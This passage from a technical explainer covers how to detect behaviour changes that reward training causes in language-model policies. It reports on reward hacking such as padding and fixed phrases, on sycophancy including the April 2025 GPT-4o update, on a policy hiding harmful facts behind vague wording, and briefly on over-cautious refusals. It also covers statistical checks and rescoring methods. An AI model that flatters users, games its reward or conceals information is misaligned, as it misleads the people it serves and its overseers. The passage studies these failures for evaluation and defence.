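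The effect is also too small to be a warning sign. If training raised the share of answers siding with the author from 40% to 60%, average length would fall by only about 25 characters. An increase of 400 characters, as in Shinoda's Llama model, would hide that drop.

### Formatting and fixed phrases

Shinoda and colleagues count formatting much as a describer's script would, by searching for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. FsfairX chose the better answer 91% of the time when it had more exclamation marks than the worse one, and 71% when it had fewer. For GRM the figures were 94% and 86%. The two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty, so each gap is only a rough measure of bias.

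Liu and colleagues built a harder test from human votes on chatbot answers, choosing cases where style and the vote conflicted. Five reward models matched the voters' choice in only 20% to 51% of these cases.

Training can amplify a small bias in the reward. Shinoda and colleagues give two answers to a question about autumn leaves, one correct and plain, the other longer, well formatted and wrong about a special "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the wrong answer −3.0312 and the right one −3.0468. By the preference formula, a rater would choose the wrong answer about half the time (50.4%). But with a weak KL penalty of β = 0.02, the optimal policy would multiply the original model's odds of giving the wrong answer rather than the right one by exp(0.0156/0.02), or about 2.2.

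Formatting changes in outputs are easy to confirm by counting, as with Gemini's tables. Fixed phrases are nearly as easy to count once a person or a language model has noticed them.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied whether a lie detector can help train honest models. They trained policies of many sizes on conversations in which an assistant knows something embarrassing, such as a data breach. To check for exploits, they gave batches of the policies' answers to GPT-4o, which scored each batch from 0 to 1 for strange text and for repetitive structure, and summarized the patterns it found.

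According to the summaries, Llama policies often ended with an offer such as "Would you like additional information?" and sometimes opened with "Certainly". The smallest Qwen policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, opened nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of these answers were truthful, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned a stylistic shortcut that earned high rewards whatever the content.

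That explanation may be right, but the test could not establish it, because GPT-4o read only the trained policies' answers and none from before reinforcement learning. In one example from the paper's appendix, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model begins its answer with "Unfortunately, no. I must disclose" both before and after reinforcement learning. An honest answer in these conversations also usually has to deliver bad news, so "Unfortunately" is a natural way to start. Counting how often the small Qwen model opened with that word before reinforcement learning would show how much of the habit was new.

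These policies were not heavily optimized either. The team held the KL divergence near 0.15, partly to avoid exploits, and the smallest Llama and Qwen policies had average exploit scores of only 0.25 and 0.30. Although the study is good evidence that a language model can name a verbal habit, it is weak evidence about how reward training produces one.

### Hedging is more than a list of words

GPT-4o's summary of the small Qwen policy mentions "hedging language such as 'However'". In one printed answer, the policy discloses that a factory employs children under 14 and continues, "However, we also have a maintenance plan for the next week." Here "However" changes the subject and expresses no doubt. A script that counts "however", "may" and "it depends" as hedging would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

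Even a perfect count of hedges doesn't show whether the doubt was justified. For example, two models could each answer 100 questions, get 60 right, and hedge on 30. If the first hedges on 25 of its wrong answers and 5 of its right ones, its hedges help a user decide which answers to check. If the second hedges on 12 wrong answers and 18 right ones, its hedges don't help, because it hedges on 30% of both its wrong and its right answers.

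Reward models tend to penalize hedging, whether the answer is correct or wrong. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of otherwise identical answers. A reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones would ideally rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. All five models significantly favoured the plain wrong answer over the hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over wrong answers dropped by 22.6% on average.

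In another test, the team labeled each correct option with low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then checked whether this choice correlated with the model's ability to identify the correct answer without labels. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five models and almost zero for the oldest. Such scores give a policy trained on them little reward for expressing confidence only when it is warranted.

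These results suggest that hedging should fall under reward training. Lamparth and colleagues found that stated confidence rose in actual training, but only under an extra condition. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against one of the reward models from Fein's study, with and without a length penalty that subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each setting, then asked them to answer general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA test and give the probability that each answer was right.

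| | Base policy | No length penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The team computed the calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. Without the penalty, the trained policies were about as well calibrated as the base policy, but with the strongest penalty they were much worse.

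Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Correcting one bias leaves the others in place, and training then increases another feature the reward model overvalues. Here the length penalty leaves less room for hedging, which the reward model already scores poorly. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. The result also comes from one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and accuracy at λ = 8 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52. Ordinary training without the penalty did no damage, so the run shows a side effect of the correction rather than the usual course of overoptimization.

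Between no penalty and the strongest one, overconfidence (the gap between confidence and accuracy) grew by 19 percentage points. Only 4 of those points came from higher confidence, a shift that few readers would notice. The other 15 came from more wrong answers, which look the same as right ones to a describer without an answer key. Such a describer would most likely report that the policy had become more concise.

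Hedging can also increase. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by other researchers in which a policy trained with a similar length penalty ended up with a different exploit, refusing requests out of excessive caution. That evidence consists of examples, not measurements. A policy's outputs may also become vaguer when it has information to conceal. One policy in the lie-detector study had information that an algorithm was short-changing poor communities, but wrote of "operational constraints" and "value discrepancies" instead. A describer could easily report this as more diplomatic or cautious language.

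The judge's instructions affect how much deception it catches. When asked only to choose between truthful and deceptive, GPT-4o called 23.5% of the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers deceptive and 57.5% of one trained policy's. With stricter instructions that also covered partial disclosure and deflection, the figures were 30% and 74%, so the measured increase from training was ten points larger. A person who could not see either verdict reviewed the trained policy's answers on which the two versions disagreed, and sided with the stricter version in 28 of 33 cases.

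### Flattery depends on the prompt

A model can only agree with a user's opinion if the user has expressed one. Suppose 3% of a general prompt set contains a user's opinion or a piece of their work, and training raises the rate of flattery on those prompts from 10% to 50%. Across the whole set, the rate rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. The difference gives an average score of 0.012, well under VibeCheck's threshold of 0.05, so the tool would discard the change in flattery even though the rate rose fivefold.

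Tests for flattery therefore put the opinion into the prompt. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models scored agreement highest in 24% to 63% of cases, and one of the newer models reached 58%. When the suggestion was right, they did so in 60% to nearly 100% of cases. The team then tried to remove the bias by deleting one direction from each model's activations. This method had reduced the biases on length and hedging, but it failed on agreement because reducing agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage.

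Shapira and colleagues, who found that agreement often outscores correction, measured the effect in more detail. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores. They tried a tentative suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") and a challenge to the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). Agreement outscored correction slightly more often after the challenge. A reward-trained model also agreed with false beliefs more often than its instruction-tuned counterpart.

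Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's bias toward agreement to the people who supply the preferences. The model learns how much to value agreement from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If raters favor the agreeing answer, because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake, the reward model will too. This can happen even when the data covers both sides of every argument, because the bias is toward whatever the user believes. The researchers suspect that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

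Their analysis also helps in choosing prompts. Training raises agreement with a mistake only slightly where the base policy almost never agrees with it. With the 7.4-fold increase in odds from the earlier example, agreement rises from 1% to 7% on a question where the base policy is nearly certain, and from 50% to 88% on one where it is unsure. A prompt set full of well-known facts could therefore miss most of the change.

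The cheapest reliable check asks each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's wrong answer included, and counts how often each policy gives that wrong answer:

extra agreement = (trained with opinion − trained neutral) − (base with opinion − base neutral)

Suppose both policies give the wrong answer 10% of the time when asked neutrally. Adding the user's opinion to the prompt raises that rate to 25% for the base policy and 45% for the trained one. Those are increases of 15 and 35 points, so the trained policy's extra agreement is 20 points. Subtracting the neutral rates matters because a policy that simply knows less would also repeat more mistakes.

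Different measures of flattery can disagree. In the Reddit data, each chatbot gave open-ended advice and, in response to a separate query, a plain verdict on whether the poster was at fault. A language model judged whether the advice sided with the poster, and its judgment matched the verdict only 72% of the time (kappa 0.43). Unlike the advice, the verdicts had no reliable link with length. A policy could thus pass a yes-or-no test and still write indulgent advice. All of these tests measure agreement, so a policy could do well on every one and still praise bad poems.

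Length penalties do not necessarily push a policy toward flattery, even though answers that agree with the user are shorter. In the training run by Lamparth and colleagues, the share of correct answers that a policy abandoned when asked "Are you sure?" showed no significant trend as the penalty grew. The base policy already abandoned 65% of them, which left less room for an increase.

The same team surveyed 30 published corrections for reward biases, and none reported enough about other features to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't be used to determine whether a correction worked, even by someone who knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, four base policies train against the same corrected reward model. Every possible score on the fixed set is identical, yet the correction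 works without side effects for one policy, makes another worse without shifting any other bias, and changes an unrelated bias in the remaining two. Distinguishing these outcomes requires examining the trained policies' own outputs. The team recommends tracking at least length, confidence and flattery in those outputs, and a describer could add features that nobody had thought to list.

Liu and colleagues edited a reward model to depend less on such features, trained policies against the original and edited versions, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the policies' outputs. The edited version led to less padding and flattery at about the same overall quality. This seems more hopeful than Fein's failed attempt, although an overall quality rating might not reveal a drop in agreement with users who are right.

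### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery after reward training is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, without recognizing the problem. Users soon complained that the updated model praised nearly everything they wrote. It also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

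OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Shapira and colleagues suspect that feedback is riskiest when the person rating the answer also wrote the prompt, as is the case with these thumbs ratings.

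Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But a trial like that has much the same weakness as the thumbs-up reward, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of it in both. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its release tests measured it, and it launched the update because the evaluations and user trial were positive.

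The testers' sense that the model was "slightly off" was in effect a vague hypothesis about the outputs that mattered. Comparing responses from before and after training, on prompts where users share plans, beliefs and drafts, might have made it specific enough to test. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add flattery evaluations to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions.

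For each shift, the table gives the cheapest useful check and a typical way for it to go wrong.

| Shift | Cheapest detector | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Word count for both answers to each prompt | The same change reappears as "more thorough" or "more careful" |
| Formatting and fixed phrases | Pattern search on both policies' outputs | Without base outputs, an old habit looks like a product of training |
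| Hedging | Stated confidence on questions with known answers | Counting "however" as doubt, or missing a fall in accuracy |
| Flattery | The same questions with and without the user's opinion | General prompts contain too few opinions to reveal the change |

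## How can one tell that a stated difference is real?

A describer's false hypotheses read as well as its true ones. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such hypotheses are wrong. They had language models look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as the kinds of request it answers without hedging, and then tested each reported pattern on 100 new queries. They tried five search methods that did not include a statistical test, and between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The study looked at single models, so the figures may differ for a comparison of two policies, but there is no obvious reason to expect a describer without checks to do better.

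### Two hundred hypotheses, ten lucky ones

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the policies are the same. Testing at the 5% level means accepting any hypothesis with a p-value below 0.05. If a describer proposes 200 hypotheses and all of them are false, about 10 will pass. A developer who reads only those 10 cannot tell that about 190 others failed.

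Testing a hypothesis on the outputs that suggested it makes a false positive even more likely, because the proposer wrote it to fit those outputs. Testing it on held-out data, such as the second half of the ten pairs in the earlier example, avoids this problem. The held-out data should include new prompts, since new answers to the old prompts can repeat a quirk of those prompts.

Testing many hypotheses produces false positives even on held-out data. Testing 200 false hypotheses on fresh outputs at a 5% significance threshold still yields about 10 findings. Retesting those 10 on another unused set of outputs leaves an average of 0.5 false positives. The alternative is to make the threshold stricter as the number of hypotheses grows.

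The *false discovery rate* is the average share of false findings among everything reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level q. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/N) · q

and keep the first i hypotheses. With N = 200 and q = 10%, suppose the twelfth-smallest p-value is 0.006 and no longer list qualifies. The procedure keeps 12 hypotheses. Two hundred false hypotheses would produce about 1.2 p-values that small, which is a tenth of the 12. N has to count every hypothesis tested, including the ones that looked hopeless and never reached the report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, enforces this by correcting for all the comparisons it runs.

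Investigating agents need a more flexible test because they look at each result before deciding whether to test again. Stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 produces far more than 5% false findings. Madras and colleagues instead use *e-values*, which behave like the winnings from a fair bet against the hypothesis that there is no difference. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how they decide when to stop. One way to convert a p-value is e = 1/(2√p), so p = 0.01 gives e = 5. If two fresh batches each give that result, their e-values multiply to 25.

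Their selection rule resembles Benjamini–Hochberg. With up to 20 hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, while four findings need only 50 each. The guarantee holds even when hypotheses overlap, which suits describers that report the same change in different words. Adding this test to the five search methods lowered the false discovery rate to around 10%, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of the lost discoveries with a method that doesn't require fixing the number of hypotheses in advance.

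### Why 1,000 outputs may be worth only 150

Suppose a developer draws 20 outputs from each policy for each of 50 prompts and finds flattery in 12% of the trained policy's outputs and 8% of the base policy's. If the 1,000 outputs per policy were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

They are not independent. A prompt that contains the user's poem may attract praise almost every time, and a question about the capital of Peru almost never. The standard correction is the *design effect*,

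1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, and 1,000 outputs carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. The same gap would then arise by chance about one time in four.

Real evaluations can understate uncertainty by similar amounts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error of a model's score on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error three times as large.

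Drawing more outputs from the same prompts helps little. With ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number of outputs from 50 prompts gives no more information than 167 independent outputs. Two outputs from each of 500 prompts, 1,000 in total, would give as much as about 770 independent ones. The prompts also need to differ from each other, and prompts generated from a few templates may not. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates.

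The safest analysis averages each policy's outputs for each prompt, subtracts one average from the other, and treats the 50 differences as the data. Matching by prompt also reduces noise, so the flattery finding might hold up under this analysis, even though it seemed not to after accounting for the design effect. Fifty prompts is about as few as one should use, since *GYROval* (2026) gives roughly 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard corrections of this type.

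### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All of this assumes that the judge labels outputs correctly. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of outputs with the behaviour that it recognizes, and its *specificity* is the share of outputs without the behaviour that it correctly passes over. If the true rate is θ, the judge will report

p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

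θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity that reports flattery in 12% of the trained policy's outputs and 8% of the base policy's. The corrected rates are 0.07/0.85 = 8.2% and 0.03/0.85 = 3.5%. Here is what happened in each 1,000 outputs:

| | Trained policy | Base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reports flattery | 120 | 80 |
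| … correctly | 74 | 32 |
| … wrongly | 46 | 48 |
| Corrected number of flattering outputs | 82 | 35 |

Most of the base policy's outputs that the judge labeled as flattery were mislabeled. Flattery more than doubled, but the raw figures show an increase of only 50%.

People have to label some outputs to measure the two error rates, and a small sample leaves those rates very uncertain. If the 95% specificity comes from 100 labelled outputs, that alone gives the 8.2% a margin of about ±4.6 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the ordinary sampling error.

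The difference between two policies is easier to pin down than either rate. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels the specificity in the numerator and leaves

θ₁ − θ₀ = (p₁ − p₀) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

so the 4-point gap becomes 4.7 points, and a modest error in the estimated specificity barely changes it. This is reassuring only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rates on both policies' outputs.

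Asking the same judge again is a poor substitute for human labels, because a judge that mislabels an output usually repeats the error. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge each item ten times. On the balanced part of their test set, the ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

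### When the judge errs more on one policy

Suppose that neither policy ever flatters anyone, but training has made the answers longer. The judge has more text to mistake for flattery, so its specificity is 98% on the base policy's outputs and 90% on the trained policy's. It therefore reports flattery in 2% of the base outputs and 10% of the trained ones, an 8-point difference that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

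None of the earlier checks would catch a false difference caused by the judge's mistakes. The judge makes the same mistakes on held-out prompts, so the finding replicates. With 500 independent outputs from each policy, the gap is more than five standard errors from zero, so it would survive any correction for testing 200 hypotheses. Correcting both policies' rates with one shared set of error rates widens the gap. If the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity averages 94% across the two policies, this correction turns an 8-point gap into 9.5 points.

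Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which judge errors reversed a comparison between two models. On biology questions with a known key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two LLM judges were much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers, and their raw verdicts made Gemma look about 12 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the apparent deficit to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model gave intervals too wide to be useful. The best method started with each model's human-labelled accuracy and used the judge's verdicts only to make that estimate more precise. It correctly showed Gemma ahead, but put its lead at about 14 points.

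A judge with good overall accuracy can still distort a comparison if its error rate differs between the conditions being compared. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that checks whether models make unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The study compared follow-up prompts, some neutral and some applying pressure. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, which most people would consider good, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, though the samples were too small to establish that the underlying rates differed. When another language model relabelled 300 matched cases, one reported difference shrank from 9.3 points to 2.3, and the true difference could easily be zero.

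Crayton gives the size of the distortion exactly. Write α for the judge's false-positive rate on a policy's outputs and β for the share of real cases it misses. The judge's net error on that policy is

b = α(1 − θ) − βθ

and the reported difference is off by b₁ − b₀. In the flattery example, θ is zero for both policies, so the distortion is 10% − 2%, the whole of the reported difference.

People can check the judge by labeling a random sample of outputs from both policies without knowing which policy wrote each one. The sample must include outputs the judge didn't flag, or the labelers won't find what it misses. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of one policy's flattery-free outputs as flattery and 10% of the other's, the usual sample-size calculation gives about 140 flattery-free outputs from each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Labeling that many takes an afternoon for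 one hypothesis but is impractical for 200, so it makes sense to check only the few findings that somebody intends to act on.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

If a behaviour appears in a share r of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent outputs is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Rate | 20 outputs | 100 outputs | 500 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% | 92% |
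| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 39% |

Describers can easily miss rare behaviours because their proposers often read only about 20 outputs from each policy at a time. If a behaviour appears in 0.5% of a policy's outputs, more than nine in ten batches of that size will contain no example of it. The judge may read thousands of outputs, but it checks only for differences the proposer has suggested.

Running the proposer on 25 different batches of 20 outputs, 500 in total, gives a 92% chance that the behaviour appears at least once. But one odd answer among 20 gives the proposer little basis for reporting a pattern, and the chance that any batch contains two examples is only about 11%. This is a reason to prefer describers that list the differences in every pair of answers before grouping them.

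A judge's flags are also less reliable when the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour appears in 0.5% of outputs, only about 8% of the outputs flagged by a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test with planted medical errors. The strongest judge's warnings would be correct 25% of the time if 1% of cases contained an error, and 63% of the time if 5% did.

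Finding no examples of a behavior still limits how common it is likely to be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the rule of three. If n independent trials produce zero cases, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Zero cases in 20 outputs is compatible with a rate as high as 14% (the rule is approximate for small samples), and zero in 520 with a rate as high as 0.57%. Comparing two low rates takes far more data. Kaur calculates that distinguishing 1% from 0.5% with 80% power requires about 3,700 prompts for each model.

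Targeted prompts, like those in the flattery tests, can reveal a rare behaviour with far fewer outputs. If a behaviour that appears in 0.5% of outputs overall appears in 10% of answers to one kind of prompt, 20 such prompts have an 88% chance of producing it at least once.

### Comparing a policy with itself

A direct way to measure how many false differences a describer reports is to run it on two identical models, as Google DeepMind did with its agent. To do this, one can draw two sets of outputs from the base policy on the same prompts, label one set "trained", and run the whole pipeline. If it reports three differences on average in this test and twelve with the real trained policy, then perhaps a quarter of the twelve are due to chance.

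Shuffling the labels is a similar check that uses the outputs already collected. For each prompt, one tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the labels "base" and "trained" on all its outputs. Swapping them one output at a time would repeat the mistake of treating the outputs as independent. After each shuffle, one recalculates the difference. If 11 of 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1.2%.

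Shuffling can also correct for the number of hypotheses. Each shuffle yields a largest z-score among the 200 hypotheses. A z-score from the unshuffled data that exceeds 95% of these maxima would be surprising even as the largest of 200. Near-duplicate hypotheses get similar z-scores in each shuffle, so they don't make the threshold needlessly strict, as they would if each counted as a separate test.

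These null tests catch chance errors but miss a judge that treats the policies differently. In the example with long and short answers, comparing the base policy with itself gives 2% flattery on both sides, so the test shows no problem. Shuffling mixes long and short answers, so both groups average about 6%, and the 8-point gap between the unshuffled groups then looks overwhelming. Rewriting answers to control for length is more useful here. If someone pads the base outputs without adding flattery and the reported rate rises, the judge is responding to length.

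### Differences that nobody reported

Every check so far tests a hypothesis already on the list, so a describer that reports one true difference and misses thirty would pass them all. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring of hypotheses has this gap.

A developer can measure *recall*, the share of real differences that a describer finds, by planting differences in the trained policy's outputs. The developer could rewrite a known share of those outputs to add a new behaviour, run the describer with no information about the rewriting, and count how many of the planted differences it reports. This test is harder and more realistic than planting differences in otherwise identical sets, because the outputs also contain the changes that training made.

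If the describer finds 12 of 20 planted differences, its recall is 60%, but with only 20 plants the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The average may also hide the most useful result, for example that the describer found nine of the ten plants that affected 20% of outputs but only three of the ten that affected 2%.

Those numbers determine how much a describer's silence is worth. Kaur's formula for a negative result multiplies the odds that a behaviour is present by

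(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the chance of a report when the behaviour is there and q₀ the chance when it isn't. Start from even odds and let q₀ be 5%. If the describer finds 90% of common plants, its silence lowers the probability of a common exploit from 50% to 10%. If it finds 30% of rare plants, its silence about a rare exploit lowers the probability only to 42%.

Someone also has to decide whether a reported hypothesis matches a planted behaviour, and generous matching inflates recall. For example, "the trained policy is warmer" could be counted as a match for flattery, extra apologies or more exclamation marks. Grading a run with no planted behaviours against the same list of 20 shows how many matches come from vague hypotheses or from changes that were already there. Recall on real exploits is probably still lower, because the planted behaviours are ones that a person thought of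 and could put into words.

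## Did the reward model cause the difference?

A hypothesis can pass checks with held-out prompts, judge corrections and shuffled labels and still describe something the reward model never rewarded, because training also changes a policy in ways unrelated to the score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training on automatically checked answers, describes an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received random rewards for its solutions to mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

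Researchers disagree about the reason. One possible cause is the training algorithm's cap on how far an output's probability can rise in a single update. The cap is a ratio, so outputs that are already likely have more room to grow. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes how this could amplify the model's existing tendencies, which for Qwen would mean reasoning in the style of computer code. Other researchers suspect that Qwen had memorized part of the test, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. Others credit the strength of the starting model. If the cap is responsible, "the trained model reasons in code more often" would be true even though no reward favoured that change.

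### Editing an output and rescoring it

The direct test is to change only the described feature and see whether the score moves. A language model adds the feature to an output that lacks it, or removes it from one that has it, and leaves the rest alone. The reward model scores both versions, and the average difference over many prompts is the feature's effect:

effect = average of [r(x, output with the feature) − r(x, same output without it)]

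This measures δ, the extra score in the odds rule, so it also gives a rough idea of whether the reward is large enough to explain the change. Suppose a feature went from 5% to 28% of outputs with β = 0.5, which takes a δ of 1 under the odds rule. If the edits give a δ of only 0.1, the rule predicts a rise to about 6%, and something else probably caused most of the increase.

Comparing outputs that happen to have the feature with outputs that don't is easier than editing them, but the difference in scores also reflects everything else that tends to accompany the feature. When OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward, it compared outputs from the same task, which rules out differences in topic. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness. Replacing each "goblin" with an ordinary noun and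 rescoring the answer would show how much the word itself raised the score.

A feature that raises the reward model's score isn't necessarily an exploit, because people may value it just as much. Suppose adding the feature raises every output's score by one point, so the preference formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose the edited version. If only 55% do, their choices correspond to an increase of about 0.2 points, and the remaining 0.8 is excess reward.

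*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports such a comparison, in which people and reward models chose between answers edited to differ in one feature. The mismatch between their preferences was over 50% for vagueness and for jargon, but only about 15% for structure, so people share much of the reward models' preference for structured answers. Language models used as judges also differed from people, most of all on length and vagueness, so replacing people with a stronger judge is risky for those two features.

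### Why a single rewrite misleads

Language models usually make the change they are asked for, but they often make others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews, using a feature that should not affect a reward model's score, which was whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. The typos caused the difference, but comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

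Their remedy is to rewrite a second time, changing the feature back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. In the example, GPT-4o restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. The estimated effect is now zero, as it should be. In general, if y′ is the first rewrite and y″ the second, the effect is

r(y″) − r(y′) if the original had the feature

r(y′) − r(y″) if it did not

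Length gives a more realistic example. The paper's appendix prints scores for eight answers from a Reddit forum, which GPT-4o made longer or shorter and then changed back. These are four of them, with the effect of being longer worked out both ways:

| Subject of the answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter games (short) | 0.1167 | 0.1546 | 0.1474 | +0.038 | +0.007 |
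| Solid-state drives (short) | 0.1339 | 0.1735 | 0.1633 | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| Aluminium foil (short) | 0.0786 | 0.0954 | 0.1041 | +0.017 | −0.009 |
| The website Digg (long) | 0.1371 | 0.1133 | 0.1099 | +0.024 | −0.003 |
| Average of all eight | | | | +0.019 | +0.002 |

With one rewrite, the estimated effect of length on reward is positive for all eight answers. With two, the average effect is about a ninth as large, and three of the eight effects are negative. Much of the apparent reward for length was probably a reward for GPT-4o's tidier prose. Eight answers are too few to prove much, but across several reward models and datasets, Reber and colleagues found that comparing unedited long and short answers also gave much larger length effects than RATE did. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One reward model was built to correct FsfairX's biases,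 including its preference for length. Measured with RATE, it improved less than it had seemed to, and it may have started penalizing complexity.

A policy's outputs are already tidy, so the error may be smaller than for Reddit posts, but it doesn't disappear. When the team rewrote a chatbot's answers twice, first to change their sentiment and then to change it back, the distribution of scores still shifted.

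Rewriting twice gives the right average effect of a feature on the score under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must be the same whether it is adding or removing the feature, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's own effect. The first assumption fails if adding a compliment makes the whole answer warmer and removing one makes it colder. Some features also cannot be edited sensibly. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so price is a minor obstacle.

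### Searching the reward model directly

Rescoring doesn't require a trained policy, so developers can test a reward model before they use it, provided they have features to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models supply them. Their search covers 20 topics, such as requests for the assistant's political opinions, one at a time:

1. Six open models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
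2. A language model reads answers to the same prompt and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The scores it sees are reversed, to encourage it to look for faults in the answers the reward model favours.
3. A rewriter adds each feature to existing answers. The reward model and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the results with the originals.
4. The search keeps the features that the reward model favours most and the judge likes least, and a language model writes variations on them. Steps 3 and 4 run for five rounds.
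5. Rewriters from three companies repeat the edits on held-out prompts.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score and the judge prefers the edited version less than half the time. This test is stricter than checking whether the reward model over-rewards the feature. The feature in the earlier example would not qualify, because 55% of raters preferred it.

The team searched Skywork-V2-8B, which topped the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2 at the time. They found 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts.

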